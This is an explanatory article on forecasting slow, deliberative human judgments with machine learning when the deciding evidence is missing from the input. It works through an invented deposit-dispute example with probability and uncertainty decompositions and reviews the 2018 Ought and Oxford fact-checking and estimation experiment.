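# Predicting slow human judgments when the deciding evidence is missing from the input

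## Slow judgments and predictors that see only part of the case

A slow judgment is one that a person reaches after extended thinking, research or discussion. Examples include a jury's verdict, a fact-checker's rating of a political claim, and a doctor's advice after a thorough examination. A fast judgment is a guess the same person makes in seconds, with little or no research. Slow judgments take hours of skilled work, so researchers have tried to forecast them with machine learning. The forecasting model is called the predictor, and its input is everything it receives about a case.

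A predictor usually receives less information than the judge eventually gathers. It may get one quoted sentence, while a fact-checker spends hours reading budget documents. A fact counts as missing evidence if it affects the slow judgment, the judge can obtain it, and the input does not include it. Several verdicts are then possible for the same input, and more computation on that input cannot determine which one the judge will reach.

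The terms "fast" and "slow" follow *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), which puts the limit for a fast judgment at roughly 30 seconds. The paper sorts judgments by how long they take and whether they use outside information, regardless of the mental process, so a sum done carefully in ten seconds is still a fast judgment. This differs from the distinction between System 1 and System 2, psychologists' names for quick intuitive thought and slow deliberate thought.

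### What the judge has and the predictor lacks

A predictor given only a politician's sentence lacks the research and discussion behind a rating from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. PolitiFact says that a writer researches the statement and recommends a ruling, and a panel of at least three editors decides. A PolitiFact editor told the American Press Institute that reporters review documents and interview experts during the process. According to WRAL, a broadcaster in North Carolina, the editors discuss questions such as whether the statement is open to another reading and how they have handled similar statements before. They then vote, and two votes decide the rating.

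In medicine, the size of the gap depends on which input the predictor gets. Benseñor (2003), in *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination?*, cites a 1975 study of 80 patients in which the patient's history accounted for 82.5% of the diagnoses, and physical examination and laboratory tests for 8.75% each. On those figures, a full transcript of the history would contain the deciding evidence for 66 of the 80 patients, but not for the 14 whose diagnoses depended on the examination or laboratory tests. A 1979 study of 630 patients, which Benseñor also cites, found the history decisive in only 56% of diagnoses.

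Predicting a lawsuit's outcome from the plaintiff's complaint is the closest real counterpart to a predictor that reads one side's story. Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022), in *ClassActionPrediction*, collected about 10,800 American class actions, lawsuits that one person brings on behalf of many, and tested whether the winner could be predicted from text in the complaint, the document that opens the suit. Wins and losses were almost equally common, so guessing would be right about half the time. Lawyers were right 53% of the time on a sample of the cases, and the language models reached 63% to 67%. Most earlier studies had used summaries of the facts written by judges or clerks. Those summaries make prediction easier because court staff have already picked out what matters and written it up in a way that supports the decision, so the input contains part of the slow judgment.

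Nearly all of the "wins" behind the 53% and 67% figures were settlements, and most of the "losses" were uncontested dismissals. The figures therefore measure how well a complaint predicts how a lawsuit ends, which is a looser target than a judge's ruling.

### Why predict slow judgments

Slow judgments take a long time to collect as training data. A machine-learning system learns from examples labelled with the right answer, and here each label is a person's final judgment. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from Ought, a research organisation that studied how machine learning could support deliberation, estimates that one label could take five hours. A million labels would then take about 2,500 years of full-time work. Data that is quicker to collect is plentiful, but it measures something else. Evans and colleagues give the example of a student looking for video lectures. Clicks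 and likes mostly record fast judgments, but the student would prefer the opinion of somebody who had tracked down the lecturer's sources, because a lecture can look useful at first glance and turn out to be full of errors.

Another reason comes from AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want. In 2014 Paul Christiano, a researcher in the field, proposed approval-directed agents in an essay available on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. In his example, an AI agent, Arthur, has a human overseer, Hugh. For each action open to it, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In one version, the system is asked what Hugh would answer if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* states the idea more briefly, in terms of how good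 the operator would consider the action "upon reflection".

The scheme is appealing because Hugh's hours of thinking are hypothetical, so he can oversee a great many decisions, each with more thought than he could give it in practice. The agent therefore acts on predicted slow judgments nearly all the time, and it can be no better than those predictions. Christiano's own example involves missing evidence. Arthur, the agent, must decide whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold.

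Ought and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, worked together on predicting slow judgments in 2017 and 2018. Evans's slides, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, describe the aim as an agent that takes the action people would approve of most after, say, five days of thought. According to the slides, an agent that instead optimises for easily collected signals, such as snap ratings or advertising revenue, may do well at first because these signals correlate with slow judgments, but the two eventually diverge.

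Evans gives two reasons for predicting a person's verdict rather than the truth. The judgments of ultimate interest depend partly on preferences, which are neither true nor false. Even for factual claims, the labels in the dataset are expert opinions, and some of them are wrong. Ought considered it equally important that the predictor recognise unfamiliar cases, so that it could act cautiously or ask a human for guidance.

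*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. No answer key exists for such a question, so the study used the considered views of experienced researchers, who scored proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The best model matched the resulting preferences on 60% of 92 proposal pairs, against an estimated 77% for human researchers, though with so few pairs each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. The models could read the proposals in full, so weaker judgment seems a likelier explanation for the gap than a withheld document.

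### Missing reasoning and missing facts

A prediction can fail because the predictor cannot do the reasoning that leads from the input to the answer, or because the input lacks a fact that the answer depends on. The Oxford project happened to use one task of each kind.

Its estimation puzzles asked people to compare two quantities without looking anything up. One puzzle asked whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at a quarter to two, is less than 15 million. Moscow has about 13 million inhabitants and the hands are more than 140 degrees apart, so the product is far above 15 million. Someone with ordinary general knowledge can work this out from the question alone, so a predictor that gets it wrong needs better reasoning.

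The other task used political claims from PolitiFact and let people search the web. The project's standard example was Mitt Romney's claim that, as governor of Massachusetts, he had cut the state's government rather than just slowed its growth. In an illustration on Evans's slides, a judge named Alice gives the claim a 50% chance of being true after 20 seconds. She moves to 40% after a minute and 20% after about five, goes back up to 25%, and settles on 0% after long research. The evidence that brings her to 0% is in the state's records. The claim's wording offers hints, such as how often politicians exaggerate about budgets, but these aren't enough to determine whether the claim is true.

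Where the line falls between the two kinds of failure depends on what a predictor has already learned. Moscow's population is not in the text of the puzzle either; the solver supplies it. A language model trained on articles about Massachusetts budgets might likewise know the truth about Romney's claim without a search, but it could not know about a council vote held after its training ended. Evidence is most clearly missing when two disputes could produce exactly the same input and still differ in the deciding fact, because no amount of general knowledge would help a predictor tell them apart.

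A stronger model or more computing time helps when reasoning is missing, but when evidence is missing, somebody has to find it. It is seldom possible to tell from the errors alone which remedy a case needs. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) used the court record to forecast whether civil cases would end in a win for the plaintiff, a loss or a settlement. They trained their model on the earlier of 102,721 cases and tested it on the later ones. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting the most common outcome. They then compared it with a simpler model that lacked the text of the filings, the results of similar past cases and the track records of judges and law firms. The extra information improved predictions in the clearer cases but not in the most uncertain ones. Lera and colleagues say they cannot tell from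 their data whether those cases stayed uncertain because the law itself was indeterminate or because the deciding information, such as what the parties knew privately, was never in the record.

### A deposit dispute

An invented case removes that doubt because we choose its causes ourselves. A tenant moves out and the landlord keeps the deposit of 1,000, citing damage. The tenant complains that the landlord had no right to keep it, and a panel either upholds or rejects the complaint. The predictor receives only the text of the complaint. The panel reads the same text and also finds out whether a signed inventory exists, meaning a list of the home's contents and their condition that both sides signed when the tenancy began. The complaint does not mention one.

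| | Chance, given this complaint | Chance that the panel then upholds it |
|---|---|---|
| No signed inventory | 60% | 90% |
| Signed inventory | 40% | 10% |

The panel and its numbers are fictional, but the importance of the inventory is realistic. The Deposit Protection Service, a British scheme that holds tenants' deposits, tells landlords that the money belongs to the tenant and that they must prove any claim on it. If their evidence is too weak, the adjudicator has to award the deposit to the tenant. The report on the property's condition at the start of the tenancy is among the most important pieces of evidence, and it carries more weight if both landlord and tenant have signed it. None of the chances in the last column is 0% or 100%, because panels given the same file do not always rule the same way.

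Probability notation makes such statements compact. Write *x* for the text of the complaint and *V* for the verdict, with *V* = 1 if the panel upholds the complaint and *V* = 0 if it rejects it. P(*A* | *B*) stands for the probability of *A* given *B*: the bar separates what is uncertain from what is already known. The example then consists of three numbers:

- P(no inventory | *x*) = 0.6
- P(*V* = 1 | *x*, no inventory) = 0.9
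- P(*V* = 1 | *x*, inventory) = 0.1

Together they imply P(*V* = 1 | *x*) = 0.58, a 58% chance that the panel upholds the complaint when only its text is known. Someone who also learns that no inventory exists should put the chance at 90%. Each figure is correct given the information it is based on.

A predictor in this position has four possible outputs. It can report the expected verdict, which is the probability-weighted average of the possible verdicts, here 0.58. It can report the whole verdict distribution, which gives the probability of each verdict, here 58% upheld and 42% rejected. It can abstain and pass the case to the panel, at a stated penalty. Or it can request the missing fact, here whether a signed inventory exists, before it predicts.

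A single ruling cannot show whether 58% was a good forecast, because 58% allows for the complaint being either upheld or rejected. The usual check is calibration, which compares the stated probability with how often the outcome occurs among cases given that probability. If a predictor says 58% for each of a thousand complaints and the panels uphold about 580, it is calibrated at that level. If they uphold 800, it is not, even though it was right to expect that most would be upheld.

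The lawsuit forecasts of Lera and colleagues pass a rough version of this test when their model is confident. When it put the probability of a plaintiff's win above 90%, the plaintiff won 97% of the time, and when it put the probability of a loss above 90%, the plaintiff lost 95% of the time. Only about one court document in twenty received a forecast that confident. Semo and colleagues asked the lawyers in their study to rate their own confidence from 1 to 5, and found those ratings a poorer guide to accuracy than the confidence of one of their language models.

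A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. Plaintiffs won 49% of the class actions in that dataset, so a forecaster who answered "49%" every time would be calibrated but couldn't distinguish one case from another. Evans and colleagues wanted predictors that "know what they know", with confident and accurate forecasts wherever the input supports them and calibrated uncertainty elsewhere.

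## How a missing fact turns one verdict into a distribution

If tenants in a thousand deposit disputes submit identically worded complaints, the predictor can't tell the disputes apart. With the chances already given, the panels uphold 540 of the 600 complaints where there is no signed inventory and 40 of the 400 where there is one, or 580 in total.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, call people "observationally identical" if they match on everything the predictor receives. Hundreds of researchers had tried to predict American teenagers' school grades at 15 from 12,942 items of survey data collected by age 9. The best algorithm scored 0.19, on a scale where 0 is no better than predicting the average and 1 is perfect prediction. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. One girl,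 Hennessey, had answered in the survey that she felt "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. In the interview she described physical fights with her mother, who sometimes kicked her out of the house. Her grade average was 1.25, but the algorithm, which could not distinguish her from other children who had given that answer, predicted 2.71.

The missing facts differed from child to child, so the interviews did not yield a short list of extra questions that would have solved the problem. Some facts, such as the sudden death of a father, arose only after the surveys. Similarly, the panel reads the landlord's reply to a complaint, but the predictor receives only the text the tenant filed before that reply was written.

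### The mixture formula

Write *z* for the missing evidence. In the deposit dispute *z* has two possible values, "no inventory" and "inventory". The chance that *z* takes a particular value and the panel then reaches verdict *v* is P(*z* | *x*) × P(*v* | *x*, *z*). Exactly one value of *z* is true in any dispute, so adding up these products over all the values gives the total chance of the verdict:

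P(*v* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> P(*z* | *x*) × P(*v* | *x*, *z*)

For "upheld" this comes to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and for "rejected" to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42. Statisticians call such a sum a mixture because it weights each distribution by how likely it is to apply. Each panel has seen the file, so the probability that it upholds the complaint is either 0.9 or 0.1, not 0.58. If several facts are missing, *z* stands for all of them together and the sum has more terms.

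The same thing happens when people ask chatbots questions. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. Release dates differed by country, so the question has several correct answers. They cite earlier work that found similar ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a well-known collection of Google queries.

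### Bayes error

A predictor that must name a single verdict makes the fewest errors by naming the more probable one, and it is wrong whenever the other occurs. If *p* is the chance that the panel upholds the complaint, the error rate for that input is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. Bayes error is the average of this rate over all the inputs the predictor may meet, and it is the lowest error rate any method could achieve from that kind of input (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*).

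The Bayes error is min(0.58, 0.42) = 0.42 when the input is only the text of the complaint. Suppose the input also states whether a signed inventory exists. The predictor then predicts "upheld" if there is no inventory and "rejected" if there is one, and it is wrong 10% of the time in each case. The Bayes error falls to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.10.

This floor, which textbooks often call irreducible, is irreducible only for a fixed input. Lundberg and colleagues point out that a new learning procedure cannot lower their version of it, and that only changing the task can, for instance by measuring something else. A larger model given the same complaint still has an error rate of at least 42%, while a very simple model that also receives one yes-or-no answer about the inventory can reach 10%.

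Two labels for the same picture can be based on different amounts of information. Ushio and colleagues discuss an example from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures for testing image classifiers. The original labels in effect came from full-size images. People later relabelled 10,000 of the pictures from versions only 32 pixels across, and their labels are more uncertain because they could see less detail.

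Extra information can never raise the Bayes error, but it sometimes fails to lower it. Suppose a fact moves the forecast probability of "upheld" from 78% to 90% in six cases out of ten and to 60% in the other four. The best guess is "upheld" in every case, with or without the fact, so the error rate stays at 22%. The fact still matters to anyone who uses the probabilities, but measuring its effect requires a more sensitive metric than the error rate.

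### How much of the spread comes from the missing fact

Variance is the usual choice. It is the average squared distance between the verdict and the expected verdict, and for a verdict coded as 1 or 0 it equals *p*(1 − *p*). For the complaint that is 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.2436. A standard result, the law of total variance, divides it into two parts:

Var(*V* | *x*) = E[Var(*V* | *x*, *z*)] + Var(E[*V* | *x*, *z*])

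E stands for an average over the possible values of *z*. The first part is the spread that remains once the fact is known, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 with or without an inventory. The second part measures how far the expected verdict moves once the fact is known. It rises by 0.32, from 0.58 to 0.90, if there is no inventory, and falls by 0.48, to 0.10, if there is one. The average squared movement is 0.6 × 0.32² + 0.4 × 0.48² = 0.1536. The two parts add up to 0.2436, and the missing fact accounts for 63% of the total.

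The remaining 0.09 is judge disagreement, the spread in verdicts among panels that have the same complete evidence. We can interpret it this way only because the inventory is the only missing fact in the example. In real data, this term would also include variation due to any other unrecorded evidence, such as photographs or a cleaner's invoice. *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2025) provides a purer case of disagreement. It used 3,152 microscope images of colon tissue, each examined by seven pathologists who did not always agree on the diagnosis.

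A poor predictor adds further error. If it forecasts 0.70 for the complaint instead of 0.58, its average squared error is 0.2436 + 0.12² = 0.258. Lundberg and colleagues call the extra 0.0144 learning error. More training data or a better model can remove at most that amount.

Uncertainty can be split the same way using entropy, which is measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Entropy is the sum of each verdict's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. A 58–42 split has an entropy of about 0.98 bits, so the verdict is nearly as uncertain as a coin toss. When the input includes the fact about the inventory, the split is 90–10 one way or the other and the entropy is about 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.51 bits, is the information this fact provides about the verdict.

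| Measure | Text only | Inventory known | Due to the missing fact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes error | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 76% |
| Variance | 0.2436 | 0.09 | 0.1536 | 63% |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 52% |

One fact explains 76%, 63% or 52% of the uncertainty, depending on the formula. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) helps make sense of this by defining uncertainty as the penalty for error that somebody should expect after choosing as well as possible. If the penalty is the squared error of a number, uncertainty is the variance. If it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, uncertainty is the entropy. If it is one for each wrong guess, uncertainty is the Bayes error. So there is no single true share of the uncertainty that the inventory explains, and the relevant figure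 depends on which mistakes matter most.

### When silence is evidence

The weights in the mixture, 60% and 40%, are probabilities *given this complaint*, including the fact that it never mentions an inventory. Suppose that of 1,000 deposit disputes, 300 lack a signed inventory and 700 have one. Suppose the complaint doesn't mention an inventory in 240 of the 300 disputes that lack one, and in 160 of the 700 that have one. Then 240 of the 400 complaints that don't mention an inventory come from disputes that lack one. That is 60%, compared with 30% of all disputes.

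A predictor that used the general rate would forecast 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 for the complaint that omits the deciding fact. It would predict "rejected" and be wrong 58% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. It should instead start from the rate among similar complaints that also omit the fact.

Without data, it is hard to tell whether a complaint's silence about an inventory is evidence for or against one. Tenants who signed an inventory may be more likely to mention it, as in these numbers, and then silence suggests there was none. But a well-advised tenant with no inventory might open the complaint with that fact, and then silence would suggest that one exists. Only a count of past cases can settle this, and the count holds only while people's habits stay the same. If the complaint form added a question about inventories, leaving it blank would mean something different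 from never having thought to mention one.

A missing entry in a medical record can carry a lot of information. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 common laboratory tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with three-year survival, whatever the result. With so many patients, even weak associations pass a statistical test. More strikingly, for 118 of 174 tests, data about when doctors had ordered the test predicted survival better than the result did.

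A sparse record often belongs to a healthy person. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. On a standard scale of physical health, where higher classes mean worse health, patients in class 4 had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in class 1. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* explains that doctors often order tests because they already suspect a problem. A predictor that filled each gap with the average result of the patients who did take the test would therefore tend to make healthy people look ill.

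### Facts that the decision-maker saw

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) tests whether doctors' judgments rest on information that never enters the data. The researchers studied emergency patients with bleeding in the gut, whom a doctor must either admit to hospital or send home. A standard risk score uses nine items, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin, each recorded in broad bands. They sorted 2,893 patients into 669 groups whose members matched on all nine. No formula based on those items can distinguish the patients within a group. If the doctors' decisions within a group still correlate with which patients later need urgent treatment, die or return to hospital, the doctors must be using other information.

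The decisions tracked these outcomes, but Alur and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because most of the groups held only a handful of patients. They then merged the patients into seven larger groups that simple decision-tree models could not usefully divide further, and found the same pattern among 724 patients held back for testing. The extra information was missing from the nine items. Some of it may have been elsewhere in the patients' files, and some came from examining the patients in person.

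Access to the missing facts did not make the doctors better forecasters overall. They admitted 86% of patients and were right 55% of the time, while a rule that admitted only patients with a risk score above 7 was right 79% of the time. The doctors were cautious, and missed only about 1% of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome. Combining their decisions with the best prediction for each of the seven groups lowered the squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance. A single decision to admit or discharge may reveal little of what the doctor noticed.

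In a second case, the target of the prediction is the decision itself. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained models to predict which defendants judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, would jail before trial. A model given only the pixels of the mug shot explained between a quarter and nearly half of the variation their models could predict. Defendants in the top quarter of this model's predictions were 20 percentage points more likely to go to jail than those in the bottom quarter. The corresponding gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences was about 5 points. Controlling for age, gender, race and skin colour hardly weakened the result.

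Two defendants with the same charge and criminal record can be identical in a predictor's input but look quite different to the judge. Adding the photograph narrows the gap but does not close it, since the judge may also have the police narrative and statements from lawyers or relatives. A defendant's face counts as missing evidence even though it is not a proper reason to jail anyone, because the task is to predict the verdict judges actually reach. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively attribute the face's influence to error by the judges. These hearings often last only a few minutes, however, so they are not a close example of slow judgment.

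The longer a proceeding is, the more a summary of it can leave out. Falconer and colleagues note that a parole board reads a case worker's report and testimonials, and that much of their content is lost in a table of recorded characteristics. *Artificial intelligence and real decisions*, a study of how judges deliberate, describes a judge who returned to fine details of a case late in the process. The study warns that two different cases can seem identical once a system has cut such details.

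### The dispute over "aleatoric" and "epistemic"

Machine learning researchers commonly distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to chance and supposedly cannot be reduced, from epistemic uncertainty, which is due to ignorance and shrinks as one learns more. Uncertainty about the missing inventory fits both descriptions. It is aleatoric because no number of past complaints will show whether this tenancy had an inventory, but it is also epistemic because a phone call to the landlord would settle the question.

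Kirchhof and colleagues raise the same difficulty for chatbots. At any fixed point in a conversation, the chatbot has only the text so far, so the remaining uncertainty looks irreducible. But the chatbot can ask a follow-up question, which makes the uncertainty look reducible. They cite a view from engineering that whether uncertainty is called reducible depends only on whether the modeller intends to reduce it. Several recent papers take similar views. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty a decision about where to stop refining a model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the distinction is clear only within a given analysis. It notes that a coin toss is the standard example of chance, yet someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict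 the result better than chance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) adds that tracking more hidden variables in a model can reveal structure in what looked like noise.

The stronger complaint is that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" remain ambiguous even when the input is fixed and its contents are declared. Kirchhof and colleagues imagine a predictor that has narrowed the possibilities to two: the outcome always happens, or it never does. Its epistemic uncertainty is at a maximum by one published definition, because the two remaining hypotheses disagree completely, but close to zero by another, because only two hypotheses are left. Disagreement between experts is also hard to classify. Falconer and colleagues class the pathologists' differing diagnoses as epistemic, since they reflect differences in training and experience, while *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds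 of uncertainty, lists label noise as aleatoric.

Bickford Smith and colleagues trace much of the confusion to a popular formula for epistemic uncertainty. It subtracts the average entropy that would remain if the model's parameters were known from the total entropy of the prediction. The algebra is the same as in the split of 0.98 bits above, except that the unknown is the model's parameters and not a fact about the case. Training on millions of deposit complaints would leave almost no uncertainty about a predictor's parameters, so nearly all of the 0.98 bits would count as aleatoric, including the 0.51 that one question about the inventory would remove.

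Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, contrast two unfinished sentences about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so a model's uncertainty about the next word reflects a gap in its knowledge. "Vänern is" has so many that no model, however large, could be certain of the next word. Where a small language model was uncertain, they checked whether a much larger one was confident, and took that as a sign that the answer was knowable. Simple classifiers using the small model's internal activations could predict the larger model's confidence well. They acknowledge that the method wrongly labels an answer unknowable when the larger model hasn't learned it either.

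*JUCAL* uses the two terms as a guide to intuition, not as exact definitions, and accepts that measuring more features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares the field's vocabulary with that of physics, describes the terms as worth knowing but inconsistently used. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves would keep them for some purposes, such as choosing which training examples to collect, if authors define them exactly. Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace the scheme.

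For slow judgments, the case against relying on the two labels seems strong, because calling uncertainty "reducible" is incomplete without saying what would reduce it. More training data reduces predictor ignorance, the gap between the predictor's distribution and the true one, but it doesn't supply a missing inventory. Neither more data nor the inventory reduces the disagreement among panels that have read the same file. A single figure for "epistemic uncertainty" does not show which of these sources it reflects.

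Even a careful split depends on having listed the right facts. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* treats doubt about whether the chosen variables fit the problem as a separate, "ontological" kind of uncertainty. A researcher who studied real deposit panels and recorded only the inventory might find that the verdicts depended mostly on dated photographs. The arithmetic would still add up, but much of what the researcher called judge disagreement would come from evidence that nobody had thought to record.

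## What quick judgments add: the 2018 fact-checking and estimation experiment

A person who needs hours to reach a verdict can usually guess within seconds, and guesses are easy to collect. Adding a guess to the predictor's input helps with missing evidence only if the person guessing knows something the input lacks.

Suppose a panel member skims the tenant's complaint and guesses the outcome. If she has only the text, she will guess "upheld" just as often whether or not a signed inventory exists, so her guess carries no information about the inventory. It can still improve a forecast, but only by helping to correct a weak predictor's misreading of the complaint or by revealing that she tends to side with tenants, which helps forecast her own vote.

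Suppose the landlord's name is on the cover of the file, which she sees but the predictor does not, and she remembers which landlords keep careful records. She guesses "upheld" in 80% of the disputes without an inventory and 30% of those with one. Out of 1,000 such complaints, she guesses "upheld" 600 times, and 480 of those disputes have no inventory. So when she guesses "upheld", the chance of no inventory rises from 60% to 80%, and the forecast rises from 0.58 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. When she guesses "rejected", the forecast falls to 0.34. A predictor that uses her guess is wrong 29% of the time, compared with 42% without it and 10% with the inventory itself.

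In symbols, a fast judgment *f* is informative about the missing fact *z* if P(*z* | *x*, *f*) differs from P(*z* | *x*). In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) detected this kind of private knowledge in the emergency doctors described earlier, using a test that doesn't require anyone to know what the missing fact is. They formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine items of the risk score, then swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors had no private knowledge, a swap should raise their accuracy as often as it lowers it. A swap would have changed their accuracy in only 44 pairs, and in 42 of those it would have lowered it. A doctor can ask, for example, whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

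The same test would work for slow judgments, with the slow verdict in place of the medical outcome. Using a slow verdict from someone other than the person who made the quick judgment would be safer, since one person's fast and slow answers may agree only because both reflect the same leanings.

### The experiment

Evans and colleagues collected about 25,000 probability judgments from more than 800 people to find out whether fast judgments could help predict slow ones. The participants were volunteers, recruited through social media, who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. They answered the two kinds of question described earlier, estimation puzzles (which the researchers called Fermi comparisons) and political claims from PolitiFact. They gave the probability that each statement was true and could revise it twice as time passed.

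| | Estimation puzzles | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Looking things up | Forbidden | Allowed, with a search engine |
| Time for the fast answer | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Further time for the medium answer | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Further time for the slow answer | 180 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |

A "slow" judgment of a political claim therefore took at most eight minutes, and people could stop sooner. The PolitiFact ratings that served as the correct answers took far more work.

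The models had to predict each person's slow answer, whether or not it was correct. If someone's slow answer gave a false claim an 80% chance of being true, the ideal prediction was 80%. The score was the average squared difference between the prediction and the slow answer, so lower is better.

Evans and colleagues hid many of the slow judgments during training to imitate a project that can collect only a few. The "light" setting kept the slow answer for 10% of the question-and-person pairs, and the "heavy" setting kept it for only 3%. For political claims, the best model's error was 0.123 with every training label available, 0.126 in the light setting, and 0.127 in the heavy setting. Always predicting 50% gave an error of 0.137, so the model kept most of its modest advantage over that constant even with nearly all the slow labels hidden. This is mildly encouraging for the idea of training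 on quick judgments, but the test was easy because the quick answers turned out to be so close to the slow ones.

The best model was a simple regression that pooled everybody's answers to a question and ignored the question's wording and who was answering. It did slightly better than film-recommendation methods, which predict a person's rating from the ratings of similar people.

### Knowing the truth and predicting the judge

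Evans and colleagues also tried two models that had the correct answers. One predicted that everyone would answer correctly with full confidence, giving 100% to true claims and 0% to false ones. The other predicted people's average response to true claims when a claim was true, and their average response to false claims when it was false.

| Prediction of each person's slow answer | Squared error, political claims | Squared error, estimation puzzles |
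|---|---|---|
| Best trained model | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| The truth, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |
| People's average answer, given the truth | 0.112 | 0.111 |

The model that was given the truth and used it as its prediction of people's slow answers did far worse than a model that always predicted 50%. Its error of 0.242 is the average squared distance between the slow answers and the truth, so it is also the volunteers' score as fact-checkers. With a search engine and up to eight minutes, they did only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything.

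A little algebra shows how far they were from the truth. Write *h* for a person's slow answer, *t* for the truth (1 or 0), and *d* for how far the answer lies on the correct side of 50%, counted as negative if it lies on the wrong side. Then

(*h* − *t*)² = (*h* − 0.5)² + 0.25 − *d*

Averaging over the political claims gives 0.242 = 0.137 + 0.25 − *d*, so the average *d* was 0.145, meaning that people leaned towards the truth by about 14 or 15 percentage points. The equation also shows that predicting the truth with full confidence beats a constant 50% only if *d* averages more than 0.25, which means answers averaging above 75% on true claims and below 25% on false ones.

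A confident prediction of the truth can be a poor prediction of people's judgments, even when many of them find the truth. Suppose a claim is false, half the judges find the evidence and answer 5%, and the other half find nothing and answer 50%. Predicting 0% gives an average squared error of 0.126, while predicting 50% gives 0.101. Predicting the average answer, 27.5%, gives 0.051, the lowest error possible with a single prediction for all judges.

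So a predictor given the deciding fact still has to estimate whether the judge will learn it. The deposit panel always finds out whether there is a signed inventory. If it discovered an existing one only half the time, and otherwise ruled as if there were none, a predictor certain that one existed should forecast 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.50.

Volunteers with a search engine would probably often miss what PolitiFact found. In *The Case for Assessing Claim Difficulty in Automatic Fact-Checking*, Singh, Das and colleagues (2021) entered PolitiFact's claims word for word into Bing. On average, fewer than 10% of the websites that PolitiFact cited appeared in the first 50 results. No written source seemed to directly address one claim, that more than 300,000 slaveholders had fought in the Union army, and PolitiFact eventually consulted historians.

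An earlier pilot with paid participants found a similar pattern. According to Evans, accuracy rose from 59% for the quickest judgments to 79% for the slowest on the estimation puzzles, but only from 56% to 65% on the political claims. Squared error tended to fall with more time on the puzzles. On the political claims it tended to rise, because people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy. Even the most accurate fifth of participants stopped improving on political claims after about 200 seconds. This fits the distinction between missing reasoning and missing evidence, although participants also seldom used all the time they had.

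For the estimation puzzles, the best trained model (0.098) outperformed even the model that was given the correct answer and predicted the average response to it (0.111). Some puzzles are hard for nearly everyone, which a model can learn from other people's answers to the same puzzle but not from the correct answer.

### What went wrong

Evans and colleagues acknowledged that their dataset was poorly suited to testing predictions of slow judgments. They had expected fast and slow answers to differ much more. When the two are nearly the same, a predictor that already has the fast answer has little left to learn. They recommended using tasks that need more research and in which each additional bit of work improves the answer slightly, so that people have a reason to continue.

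Differences between people were also hard to tell from noise. The median participant answered five questions. When the researchers ranked people on half of the puzzle data and checked the ranking on the other half, they could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally accurate. That undermined the recommendation methods, which depend on identifying similar people. The answers also contained little information, since people were either nearly certain or very unsure on many questions.

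The experiment had fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, too few for a model to learn to predict from a question's wording whether people would find it difficult. The language models the team tried overfitted, meaning they learned quirks of the training questions that did not carry over to new ones.

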